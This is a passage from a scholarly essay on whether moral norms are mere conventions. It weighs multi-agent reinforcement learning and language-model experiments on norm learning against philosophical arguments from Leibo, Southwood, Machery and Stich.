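The results also suggest a reason why pointless rules could persist, in addition to two that other researchers had already proposed. One is that silly rules may serve as badges of membership that take little effort to display and help people cooperate with their own group. The other is that they may survive because nobody knows which of the group's customs are vital, so each generation does best to copy them all. Köster and colleagues think these explanations are probably right but don't fully account for how many silly rules there are, given the effort people put into enforcing them. Practice at enforcement would be another benefit that could help explain that effort.

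However, they point out that a benefit to the group doesn't show why silly rules evolved. To explain that, the benefit would have to outweigh whatever individuals gain by ignoring the rules while their neighbours uphold them. The earlier model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues comes a little closer to explaining persistence, because groups with many undemanding silly rules outlast others when confidence falls, and their rules survive with them. Neither model explains why a society has its particular silly rules. The Awá could have gained the same benefits by insisting on bright feathers and mocking the man who used dark ones.

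The experiments don't support claim 4, that no norm has a justification apart from social practice. If anything, they make it harder to tell which norms lack such a justification. Someone in the berry world who asked why eating the harmless berry was wrong could learn from the other agents' behaviour only that they punish it. But a researcher who watched the whole population could explain that the taboo had, for a while, saved some agents from being poisoned.

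## Agents and language models that learn what the norms are

In the berry world, the researchers chose which berries were taboo, so the experiment couldn't show where the content of a rule comes from. In other experiments, agents have to work out the rules themselves, and sometimes they create rules that nobody planned. These experiments could show whether rules that prevent harm arise, spread or last more easily than arbitrary ones.

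### Learning what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) tests reinforcement learning agents in two games. In the first, 16 agents share a field with 384 places where red, green or blue berries can grow. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one. But half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and half get 2 for a green one, with 1 point for any other colour. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey if it only eats, so its neighbours can see what it has been doing.

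Agents can "zap" a neighbour with a beam. One zap freezes the neighbour for 25 time steps, and a second zap soon afterwards takes 10 points from it. Whenever an agent has a neighbour in range, a public record shows what the agent saw and whether it zapped the neighbour. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval.

Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that takes a scene as input and predicts whether the group would disapprove. The agent gets an extra 0.2 points for a zap when its classifier predicts disapproval and loses 0.4 for a zap when it doesn't.

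This arrangement can turn a small chance difference in zapping into a rule. In training, the classifier gives zaps and non-zaps equal total weight, although non-zaps are far more common, so in effect it marks as disapproved whatever is zapped more often than average. Suppose agents meet equal numbers of grey and blue neighbours, and by chance zap 6 per cent of the grey ones and 4 per cent of the blue ones. An ideal classifier would give grey neighbours a score of 0.55 and blue ones 0.44. Because the cut-off is 0.5, agents now gain by zapping grey neighbours and lose by zapping blue ones. The gap in zapping rates widens, the classifiers become more confident, and grey agents learn to start planting.

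In the second game, agents must clean a river with two kinds of pollution, and apples grow well only if most agents clean the same kind. In both games, groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more than groups without them, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They didn't zap less overall, so the gain must have come from changes in whom they zapped and when.

### Groups that settled on blue

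The berry groups didn't all choose the same colour, and some settled on blue. The table below shows how bad a choice blue is. It uses the game's growth rates and assumes that agents eat every berry as soon as it appears, whatever its colour.

| Field | Berries per 1,000 steps | Points for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all green | 369 | 553 |
| All blue | 369 | 369 |
| One third of each colour | 123 | 164 |

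Every agent would do at least as well with all red or all green as with all blue, and half would do better. But a blue field gives the group more than twice as many points as a mixed one. Blue is therefore an inferior norm but not a harmful one like foot-binding, which left people worse off than they would have been with no rule. Vinitsky and colleagues think their agents might settle on harmful or deeply unfair norms in other games, but they didn't test this.

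The behaviour of these groups is closer to norms as Leibo and colleagues define them than that of the berry world. An agent zaps grey neighbours partly because others have done so, and if others had zapped different neighbours, it would have learned to zap those instead. The pattern of disapproval is therefore a convention, although the agents follow it because the researchers built in a reward for doing so.

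A group can enforce two rules in the first game, one against eating without planting and one against planting the wrong colour. The first rule protects everyone's food supply, while the choice between red and green is arbitrary. But an agent learns both rules from the colours of the neighbours that others zap, and its classifier has no information about who gets hurt. So, as in the berry world, agents treating the two rules alike would not be evidence for claim 3, that the human mind doesn't treat moral norms as a special kind.

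Useful rules did not always last. In one run, the agents went back to eating without planting. In the second game, Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after a certain point, because otherwise the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing what the group punishes, the classifier gets no more examples and loses the rule. A domain theorist would expect a rule against hitting to be easier to recover, because people could tell what was wrong with hitting from the next victim's cry, a second source of information that these agents lacked.

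Suppose the agents could also steal from one another. A victim could protect its remaining berries by zapping the thief, which would freeze it. Early zaps would therefore hit thieves more often than they would by chance, and the classifiers would amplify the pattern. Groups would then probably agree to ban theft more reliably than they agree to ban a colour. But the same process could produce unfair rules. Agents already zap rivals for a berry, and these zaps are recorded as disapproval. If some agents were better placed to fire, the group might learn that the weaker ones shouldn't eat.

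### Learning rules without punishment

Agents can also learn rules in a world without sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) designed agents that assume everyone around them follows the same rules, and infer those rules from what others do. The agents pick apples, clean a river and pay one another for work. They consider 68 possible rules, including "don't take apples from someone else's land" and "don't move while facing east".

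An agent initially gives each rule a probability of 5 per cent and follows the rule once that probability reaches 95 per cent. It updates the probability with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the observed events are under that hypothesis than under the alternative.

Suppose a newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 19 that a rule forbids taking apples from a neighbour's tree, then watches an agent walk around the tree instead of taking any. To use invented numbers, say agents do this 90 per cent of the time if the rule exists and 30 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Each detour the newcomer sees then multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.9/0.3 = 3.

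| Detours seen | Odds of the rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |
| 6 | 729 to 19 | 97% |

After six detours, the newcomer starts to obey the rule. People take the apples 10 per cent of the time if the rule exists and 70 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If the newcomer then sees someone take them, the odds that the rule exists fall by a factor of seven, and the probability drops to 85 per cent. Two more detours bring the probability back above the threshold.

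The calculation would be the same for the rule about facing east. In both cases, the newcomer learns from seeing others avoid something they would otherwise have done. The newcomer would learn nothing from a detour around a bare tree, because agents have no reason to go there. This makes some moral rules hard to learn by watching people obey them. Most people don't want to torment strangers, so a child who sees them refrain can't tell whether a rule forbids it. The child learns more from how people react on the rare occasions when someone does it.

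In the experiment, a newcomer joined three agents that already followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 time steps, whereas reinforcement learning agents can need millions. By the end, it had learned 83 per cent of the five rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had adopted were ones the others followed. For example, it sometimes concluded that agents mustn't move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, because the others cleaned the river regularly and it never saw anyone move when the river was that dirty.

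### Which rules lasted

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew no rules. Groups passed on a rule against picking apples where few were left, even when agents lived for only 50 steps. They forgot the duties to clean the river and to pay for work, and lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably prevent this.

The cleaning duty improved the group's welfare much more than the apple rule, which had little effect. But every agent could demonstrate the apple rule at almost any time, while only agents in a particular role had to clean, and only when the river was dirty. A rule's survival therefore depended more on how easily newcomers could observe it than on how much good it did.

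In another experiment, three agents started without any rules but came to agree on some, because each tried out rules it thought might exist and the others took this as evidence that they did. Many of these rules were silly. A useful rule, that agents in one role must clean the river, appeared in 8 of 13 runs. A ban on moving while facing east appeared in 6 runs, and a ban on taking apples from other agents' land in 4.

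This result doesn't rule out that rules against theft have an advantage over silly ones. The land markings had no effect on anyone's points, so an agent lost no more when a neighbour took apples from its land than when the neighbour took them from elsewhere. The experiment included rules that benefited the whole group, but no offence with an identifiable victim.

### What makes the agents comply

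According to Claim 1, people learn norms from others, and others' approval and disapproval keep those norms in place. These agents fit the first part but seem to be a counterexample to the second, since their rules lasted for generations without any punishment.

Leibo and colleagues could reply that these rules aren't norms, because their definition of a norm requires a pattern of sanctioning. On that view, the agents have conventions, like friends who always meet at the same spot for lunch. But the agents don't treat the rules as optional. Even when nobody sees it, an agent that breaks a rule it believes in loses 1 point, the same amount it gains from eating an apple.

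Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say they built in this penalty because they wanted to study how agents learn what the rules are, and because designers can often give machines a motive to comply. The penalty works like a guilty conscience, but the experiment doesn't explain where people get one. Children might acquire it from years of disapproval, in which case sanctions would still be essential, but earlier in life. A domain theorist would say that, for rules against harm, a guilty conscience comes partly from seeing what the harm does.

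Without the penalty, an agent would take its neighbour's apples whenever it gained by it. In the worked example, one theft lowers observers' confidence in the rule by as much as nearly two detours raise it. If agents took the apples on more than about 36 per cent of occasions, observers would become less confident in the rule, and those who still obeyed might give up too. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn rules without sanctions, but not that a community of people who are tempted to break its rules could do without sanctions.

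### Language models that agree on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used language models instead of agents that start without any culture. In most runs, 24 copies of a model played a naming game in random pairs. In each round, each player picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. A player saw only the results of its own last five rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

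All four models settled on a shared letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also did so. As in Lewis's telephone problem, the payoffs didn't favour any one letter over another.

Some letters were more likely to win than others, however. In a simpler version, the only options were Q and M. Copies of each model chose the two letters about equally often when they had nothing in memory. But M won in all 40 runs with Llama 3 and all 40 with Llama 3.1, in 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and in 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

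The bias developed as the copies reacted to their early rounds. A copy of Llama 3.1 that played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this gave M a small lead, which grew as more copies met partners already using it.

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added copies that always played the other. The table shows how many of these committed copies it took to convert the whole group.

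| Model | Size of group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Centola and colleagues found that a minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change a convention among people. Among the language models tested, which are now old, the share needed ranged from zero to two thirds, so there is no single figure for how large the group must be.

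The Llama 3.1 result is a problem for both main theories of convention. Every copy of the model had only successful rounds with Q in memory, so payoffs and precedent both favored Q, yet the group drifted to M. The cause must therefore be a bias in the model itself. Leibo and colleagues can accommodate this, because in their theory a person's next action depends on the trained network as well as on memory. But the result means that even an arbitrary convention may owe its content to something other than precedent.

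This result also weakens an argument against conventionalism, which treats the fact that nearly every society forbids killing as some evidence that the opposite rule would not have served as well. Nearly every group of Llama models agreed on M, even though Q would have served exactly as well. Groups of similar minds may agree because of a shared bias. The argument therefore needs independent evidence that the rule does some good, which is easy to supply for a ban on killing but harder for, say, a taboo on incest between consenting adults.

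The naming game can't show more than this about moral rules, because neither letter hurts anyone. Nobody disapproves of a player who picks the wrong letter either, so the shared letter is a convention but not a norm. Researchers could add harm by making one letter take points from a bystander. But if groups then avoided that letter, it might only be because the models had already learned from their training text not to hurt people.

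### Inferring a stranger's rules

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created *NormGym* to test whether language models can learn rules they couldn't have read about. It has 50 arbitrary rules. In one community, for example, the queue has to bend left, and in another, people may move only on even-numbered turns. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café and has 200 steps to work out the local rule while running errands. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks the rule. The model then has to complete new errands without breaking it.

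The table shows how often the three strongest models did this.

| Model | Same café | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |

Four smaller models almost never succeeded. The errands were easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time when Li and colleagues told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. People reached 88 per cent, which shows that the task is possible, but this figure counts only the best performance on each of the 25 rules they tried and doesn't measure how well people usually do.

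The models' guesses about the rule improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after someone else had, and hardly at all when they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody could go near members of another social group. It then saw other agents do so 173 times without a penalty, but revised this only after its own move brought a penalty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, by contrast, learned entirely from watching others. The difference shows that the evidence a learner can use depends heavily on its design, so neither result shows how people learn.

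Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying other people's habits. They chose eight rules that it had followed perfectly and gave everyone else in the café an irrelevant habit that nobody enforced, such as leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded every time with six of the eight. It could therefore usually distinguish a norm from a mere regularity, as a theory based on sanctions requires people to do.

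### Mistaken rules and silly rules

At the end of the learning period, the models stated what they thought the rules were. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated, 43 per cent were spurious, meaning neither part of the community's rule nor implied by it. For example, in the community where the queue had to bend left, Claude Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added that people had to leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas.

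A spurious rule, unlike a silly one, does not exist in the community. The rule about the queue is silly because the direction of the bend affects nobody's welfare, but it is real because the community punishes anyone who ignores it. The rule about the exit route exists only in the model's description. The model has made a mistake about the community, as a tourist might by concluding that nobody in Spain may eat dinner before nine.

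But a mistake can become a silly rule if enough people make it. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's three agents started without rules, any rule that one of them inferred was false at first. It became the group's rule once the others had seen that agent obey it and inferred it too. This could also explain why pointless rules are so common, even if they don't benefit anyone. In *NormGym*, the model's errors can't spread this way because scripts control everyone else.

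Since all 50 rules are arbitrary by design, *NormGym* can't show whether models learn rules against harm more easily. Adding such rules would make it hard to tell what a model had learned during the test. A model that quickly worked out that nobody may block the hospital door might have learned this from the red crosses, or might have learned it before the test.

### Asking language models Turiel's questions

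The most direct comparison would be to give language models the moral–conventional task, but no published study appears to have done this, though researchers have given models many other moral tests. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, describes many tests based on moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and others based on Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

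Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did the closest study, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, which looked inside 14 fairly small models. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. One phrase in each pair was worse, either morally or by another standard such as etiquette, prudence or good reasoning. They then looked for the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that make a model favor the better phrase.

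The attention heads that mattered for moral judgments mattered equally for the other kinds of judgment. Removing them weakened the models' preferences by a fifth to a quarter, whether the offence was cruel, rude or merely unwise. This seems to support claim 3, at least for these models. But when Liga and colleagues asked what kind of matter a phrase described, every model usually gave the same category as human judges (81 to 92 per cent of the time). In seven of the eight models they tested further, removing information about the category weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11 per cent, and other judgments by less or not at all.

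So the models use largely the same components to judge different offences, but still represent what kind of offence each one is. The shared components also respond when something good or bad simply happens to a person, so they aren't specific to norms. Only about a fifth of the non-moral pairs about conduct concerned etiquette, the standard closest to convention. The study didn't test whether a model would excuse rudeness, but not cruelty, if someone in authority permitted it.

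Two other studies suggest that models may give authority more weight than Turiel's children did. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes stories with an explicit command, such as an order for soldiers to stand down while civilians are in danger. Changing the circumstances of these stories greatly changed people's judgments but hardly changed the models'. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses 264 scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule lets someone else suffer a loss that openly breaking the rule would prevent. The models' restraint depended on the rule rather than on whether it avoided harm. Still, a model that obeys a rule that lets harm happen could also say that hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it.

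### Why the right answers would not settle the question

A capable model would very likely give the expected answers to Turiel's questions. Its training text probably includes descriptions of his experiments and many conversations in which people say that hitting hurts and that pajamas are against the dress code. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the relationships between moral concepts inside models reflect patterns in their training text.

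The answers might also be weak evidence of how a model makes decisions. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), 13 models responded to classic dilemmas almost entirely with reasoning from Kohlberg's two highest stages of moral development, which few people reach consistently. Yet some models justified one action and chose another.

Even so, if a language model could correctly apply the moral–conventional distinction to offences that nobody had written about, that would show that a learner can acquire the distinction from what people say, without ever having been hit or seen a playmate cry. This would make it more plausible that children learn the distinction from how adults talk, but it wouldn't show that they do, or explain why people talk about the two kinds of offence differently.

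Researchers could learn more by controlling a model's training text. They could train it on stories about a community where people's comments contradict the harm in front of them, whereas they couldn't raise children in such a community. The stories would describe the effects of invented acts, and the characters would call a harmless act cruel and a painful one bad manners. The model's answers would match the comments if they treated the painful act as fine with permission, and the described suffering if they treated it as something nobody could permit. To keep ordinary human morality from determining the answers, the researchers would also have to remove it from the rest of the training text, which would be very hard because so much of what people write depends on it.

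## Philosophical arguments over whether any norm is more than a convention

Experiments on children, adults and machines mostly bear on how people learn norms and think about them. Claim 4, that no norm has a justification apart from social practice, needs a different kind of argument. Leibo and colleagues seem to come close to asserting this claim in one sentence of the 2024 paper, where they write that if people stopped treating a behaviour as inappropriate, "it would cease to be so".

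### If people stopped disapproving

Queueing fits the view that norms are conventions well. Suppose the customers of a café gradually stop glaring at people who push in. After a few years, everybody crowds round the counter and the barista serves whoever catches her eye. Pushing in is no longer inappropriate there, and it is hard to see what would still be wrong with it. The only difficulty is the transition, because a customer who has waited ten minutes, trusting others to wait too, has a real complaint against the first person who pushes in front of her.

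Suppose that police officers stop objecting when their colleagues torture suspects, and that the public comes to approve. By the same reasoning, torture has become appropriate in that society, but most people would say it is still wrong.

The sentence is about appropriateness, which the theory defines by a society's pattern of approval and disapproval, so it is true of torture almost by definition. A reader who takes it to be about wrongness needs an extra premise:

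1. If people stopped treating torture as inappropriate, it would not be inappropriate.
2. An act that is not inappropriate is not wrong.
3. Therefore, if people stopped treating torture as inappropriate, it would not be wrong.

Leibo and colleagues neither assert nor fully reject the second step. They deny that "appropriate" corresponds neatly to "morally good", but when they write that people now see slavery as abhorrent, they leave open whether it was wrong when most people accepted it.

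According to the theory of appropriateness, appropriateness is like the meanings of words, which depend only on how enough people use them. The comparison suits appropriateness better than wrongness. Once we know that English speakers use "dog" for dogs, there is no further question about whether the word really means that, but we can still ask whether the people in a town should approve of beating prisoners even if we know that they all do.

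A conventionalist can avoid saying that torture would become acceptable if a society approved of it. In an old riddle, a dog would still have four legs if people called its tail a leg, because we are using "leg" in our own sense. Similarly, we can say that torture would still be wrong in that society, because our norm against it applies there too. However, the people of that society could condemn our squeamishness in the same way, so this answer gives neither side a reason that the other lacks.

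### What it means to call something moral

In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues explain moral talk as a kind of sanction. On their account, someone who announces that X is moral asserts that the community approves of X and disapproves of its opposite, that the norm is important enough to take precedence over others, and that it applies widely or even to everyone. Hearing this makes people more likely to do X, and gossip spreads the message to people who weren't there.

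Each part of this account resembles an older proposal. In *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, Stich (2019) reviews philosophers' attempts from the 1950s to the 1980s to define morality. Some held that moral norms override all other norms, and some held that neighbours reproach people who break them. R. M. Hare held that a moral rule must be universalizable, meaning that it uses general descriptions and no names. Hare's requirement doesn't guarantee that a rule applies widely, since a rule only for people with four left-handed grandparents would meet it.

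The claim about importance is open to counterexamples. Stich would bet that most people think it worse to turn up naked at a grandmother's funeral than to steal an eraser. Yet the theft is the more typical moral offence, and a person can call it immoral and still think it hardly matters. The claim about community approval has a more serious problem.

### The dissenter

A white woman in South Carolina in 1850 might tell her neighbours that slavery is immoral, knowing that nearly all of them approve of it. She would be telling them that they are wrong, and a vote would show only how many of them disagreed with her. If she were instead asserting that her community disapproved of slavery, she would be lying, and a neighbour could refute her by taking a vote.

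The account also implies that a reformer's moral claim is false until enough people agree with it. "Slavery is immoral", for example, would have been false in 1850 and become true later.

This old objection to moral relativism doesn't accuse relativists of denying all moral facts. Kagan points out in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that a relativist does believe in facts of some sort. Whether they count as moral facts depends on what one takes morality to require, such as that its basic principles be universal. There is a fact about what white South Carolinians approved of in 1850, but it doesn't seem to be the fact the woman is talking about.

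Perhaps she is speaking for a wider community. Britain had already abolished slavery in most of its empire, and more than half of South Carolina's population was enslaved and had every reason to disapprove. This is a good answer to the claim that the society as a whole approved of slavery. But her claim shouldn't depend on how many people agree with her. She would have been just as right if enslaved people had been a tenth of the population and no other country had abolished slavery.

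She could instead be speaking for a future community. Her remark would then be a prediction, but she might think both that slavery is wrong and that it will last for ever. A defender of slavery could also predict that future generations will approve of it, and whichever of them predicted correctly would have been right about its morality. One could avoid this by requiring the future people to be well informed and to have thought carefully, but that assumes careful thought would lead people to agree, which Leibo and colleagues doubt.

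Many real abolitionists appealed to norms their opponents already accepted, such as the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. The theory can easily accommodate this, because it allows a community's explicit norms to conflict with its habits. On this reading, the woman means that slavery violates her neighbours' own principles. However, some neighbours might believe, without contradicting themselves, that certain people exist to serve others. She would have no shared principle to use against them, but she would presumably still think they were wrong.

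The reply that best suits the theory is that she is trying to change what people approve of, not reporting it. Leibo and colleagues describe populations in which many people dislike a norm but keep quiet because they expect to suffer for speaking out. As more people abandon the norm, it becomes easier for others to do the same. Leibo and colleagues also follow March and Olsen in holding that demands for reform often come from people's sense of who they are. For example, the woman might believe that a Christian doesn't own other people.

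This explains why she speaks and why her neighbours are angry, but it doesn't explain what her sentence means. People can use the same words without disapproving of anything:

1. If slavery is immoral, then helping to catch runaways is immoral.
2. Slavery is immoral.
3. Therefore, helping to catch runaways is immoral.

A slaveholder could accept the first line without disapproving of slavery. But the argument is valid only if "slavery is immoral" means the same thing in both lines, so its meaning can't simply be an act of disapproval. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem. Those who think moral language expresses attitudes have proposed several solutions, but none is generally accepted.

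A remark's effect can also differ from its content. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking causes cancer discourages smoking, but her statement is about cancer. Leibo and colleagues could keep the idea that moral talk works as a sanction and drop their claim about what it asserts. The theory would then no longer imply that the dissenter is lying or mistaken. It also wouldn't settle whether slavery was wrong, which would fit their decision to take no stance on whether some moral norms are timeless.

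### Southwood on the grounds of a judgment

The dissenter condemns slavery because of what it does to people, not because of what anyone approves of. Southwood argues that this difference in grounds separates moral judgments from conventional ones. He rejects two more familiar views. The Form View holds that moral judgments have a special logical form, such as being universal or unconditional. The Content View holds that they have a special subject, such as respect for persons, while conventional judgments are about things like tradition or appearances. Turiel combines the two by asking both whether people generalise a judgment and whether it concerns harm, justice or rights.

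According to Edmundson's Jotwell review, Southwood thinks that both views face counterexamples and don't explain the distinction in the right way. Two hosts might agree, for example, that nobody should humiliate a waiter in front of guests. One thinks so because it degrades the waiter, and the other only because people of their class don't do it. Their judgments have the same content, but the second is conventional. On Southwood's Grounds View, the distinction therefore depends on the justification people have in mind, or would give if pressed.

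A moral judgment can still take social practices into account, as long as they matter only indirectly. Driving on the right in Britain is morally wrong because it could kill someone. The British practice of keeping left matters only because it makes driving on the right dangerous. Southwood's own example is the judgment that people have a general duty to obey the law, which is about a social practice but doesn't rest on one.

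The Grounds View classifies judgments, rather than rules, as moral or conventional. One customer may object to a queue-jumper because she has been relying on others to wait their turn, and another because "we queue here". The first judgment is moral and the second conventional, although both customers are enforcing the same rule. So it may be a mistake to ask whether the rule itself is moral or conventional.

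Edmundson raises a difficulty for the Grounds View. An Oxford don might defend the custom of passing the port by appealing only to a general value it embodies, such as courtesy. His judgment then doesn't rest on the practice, but many people would still want to call it conventional. Southwood replies that this justification leaves out the fact that the practice is *ours* and that we are attached to it. That may be true of most people who care about such customs, but it isn't true of this don. A better reply is to accept that his judgment is unusual and not conventional.

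A conventionalist might object that all grounds depend on social practice. On Leibo and colleagues' view of justification, even "it hurts" counts as a reason only among people who accept it as one. But people can rely on a practice without giving it as their reason. A nurse who reads a thermometer relies on the Celsius scale, which is a convention, but she calls the doctor because the patient has a fever. Similarly, the dissenter relies on her society's ways of arguing, but the reason she gives against slavery is what it does to people.

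In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) argue on more general grounds that no norm is a special kind of convention, because norms and conventions differ in both concept and function. One reason to think so is that a norm can persist after most people stop following it. The people of a town may still believe that nobody should drop litter, and scold those who do, long after nearly everyone has started doing it. If Southwood and Eriksson are right, even the rule about the port is not a convention, for reasons unrelated to morality. Leibo and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their definition requires only the disapproval to be conventional.

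### Morality as a historical invention

Southwood assumes that there is a distinction to explain. Edouard Machery, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, questions whether all cultures draw it. In *Delineating the Moral Domain* (2012), he urged researchers to work out how moral norms differ from other norms. His chapter in the *Atlas of Moral Psychology* is titled "Morality: A Historical Invention". On his view, people everywhere have norms, but only some cultures came to single out certain norms as moral. Morality would then resemble writing, which billions of people now learn but humans did without for most of their history.

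Stich's 2019 paper reaches a related conclusion without making the historical claim. He considers three ways to define a moral judgment: describing how people ordinarily use the word "moral", proposing a better use, or looking for a natural kind, as Kumar does.

Philosophers made little progress with the first two, and Stich thinks evidence of cultural differences makes the first even harder. Levine and colleagues gave Mormon, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and secular Americans a long list of judgments and asked which were moral, and the five groups gave very different answers. Buchtel and colleagues found that Chinese and Western participants also classified different offences as immoral. A philosopher who analyses "our" concept of morality therefore has to say whose concept it is and why it matters more than anyone else's.

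Stich thinks that the features Turiel proposed occur without one another too often to define a natural kind. He suspects that "moral judgment" covers several different kinds, and that researchers may eventually stop using the term. If so, some old disputes would have no answer. For example, in 1957 the philosopher John Ladd described a largely self-interested code of conduct among the Navajo, and others debated whether it was a morality at all. Stich thinks it is too early to be confident about any of this.

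The survey evidence doesn't establish that some societies lack a moral category. People who disagree about which judgments are moral may all have the category, just as people who disagree about which foods are delicious all have the idea of delicious food. To support Machery's thesis, researchers would need to find a society that treats none of its norms as special. The Indian participants in Shweder's study don't fit that description, because they seemed to treat nearly all of their norms as moral. The seven societies that Fessler and colleagues studied don't fit it either, since most people in each showed part of Turiel's moral pattern by condemning acts such as rape even when an authority approved of them.

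Machery's thesis also differs from the theory of appropriateness in that it is about the category of moral norms, while Leibo and colleagues make a claim about the norms themselves, which they think depend on precedent and sanctions. A category can be a recent invention even if the things in it are not. Linnaeus introduced the class of mammals in 1758, but whales had been feeding their young on milk for millions of years. Similarly, a society might have invented the idea of a moral norm and used it to pick out acts that had always been wrong.

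The two views also differ about moral talk. Leibo and colleagues hold that people moralise whenever they claim that a norm is especially important and applies widely. Any society could do this without a word for "moral", so their account gives no reason to think that moralising began at a particular point in history. Machery's thesis also allows that people who grow up with the category of moral norms think about them differently from other norms. If so, claim 3, that the mind doesn't treat moral norms as a special kind, would be false of these people, even though they would have learned the distinction from their culture.

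Leibo's group cites a review by Machery and Stich against Turiel. The review, which is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the moral–conventional distinction, is more cautious than the citation suggests. Machery and Stich describe the evidence on both sides and conclude that it is "very much an open question" whether Turiel's criteria pick out a natural kind.

### Values that look alike from the inside

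That citation appears in a 2025 paper by Leibo and colleagues, whose title compares progress to sewing a quilt. The image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who preferred it to the idea that moral progress means seeing something true more clearly. Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They prefer to treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it.

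Leibo and colleagues draw part of their argument from Michael Walzer, who distinguished "thin" moral principles that many cultures share from the "thick" morality of a particular culture. Children absorb both together. Leibo and colleagues argue that people who use only their own culture's vocabulary can't tell which kind they are relying on, since breaking either kind of rule brings the same punishment. They conclude that we shouldn't assume people will converge on any kind of question, even a factual one, because what counts as good evidence also depends on a community's norms.

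In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that rational people don't need to agree on values, because reason doesn't dictate what anyone should value. Leibo's group replied that values depend on society, because conventions, norms and institutions produce them. Anyone who tries to identify the values that all humans share will do so by the standards of their own culture, and outsiders may see this as an attempt to impose those standards.

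This argument is a good reason for humility about which of our values are universal. But one of its premises is doubtful, because Larry Nucci and Maria Nucci observed that schoolchildren responded quite differently to moral offences than to breaches of convention.

There could be two kinds of value even if people couldn't tell them apart. People occasionally die after mistaking death caps for edible mushrooms, and they can make that mistake only because the mushrooms are different species. Leibo and colleagues also assume there is a difference between the kinds of value when they ask how anyone can tell whether a cherished rule is "really critical for cooperation". Their argument therefore doesn't support claim 3, and still less the view that all norms are equally arbitrary.

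The argument is also about what people can tell from inside a culture. People can often find out which norms are widespread by comparing societies, and can find out whether a rule does any good by studying its effects, but these are separate questions. Adding ash to maize is a local custom that protects people's health. In the naming game, the letter M was nearly universal among the Llama models but no better than Q.

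Lasting disagreement also doesn't show that there is nothing to be right about. Leibo and colleagues give the example of Christians, who believe that each person has an indivisible soul, and Buddhists, who deny it. The two sides have disagreed for many centuries, but they can't both be right. Leibo and colleagues also compare the axiom to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. However, which geometry describes physical space is a question for physics, and whether people's values converge is likewise an empirical question, as Leibo and colleagues accept. They argue that some disagreements persist despite more education and time to think, but allow that better information could settle others.

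Another reader of the paper worried about communities that regard an atrocity as an essential part of their culture. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They accept that many people condemn war crimes, but they describe these condemnations as principles that help diverse groups live together, rather than as timeless values. This lets them oppose most atrocities, but the reason is strange, because a government might wipe out a small, isolated people without endangering the peace among everyone else, and the massacre would be just as wrong.

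### What psychology can contribute to justification

Whether the mind has a special category for moral norms doesn't settle whether any norm has a justification beyond social practice. People might all put the norm against cruelty in such a category and be mistaken about its justification, just as nearly everyone once wrongly believed that the sun went round the earth. And if the mind has no such category, some norms could still have that justification, because one mental system could handle both justified and unjustified rules.

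Psychology can affect justification less directly, by showing that a person's stated reason isn't what sustains their judgment. Some of Haidt's participants said eating a dead pet was wrong because it could make the family ill. They kept condemning it after the interviewer pointed out that the family had cooked the meat thoroughly. They may still have been right to condemn it, but they needed a better argument.

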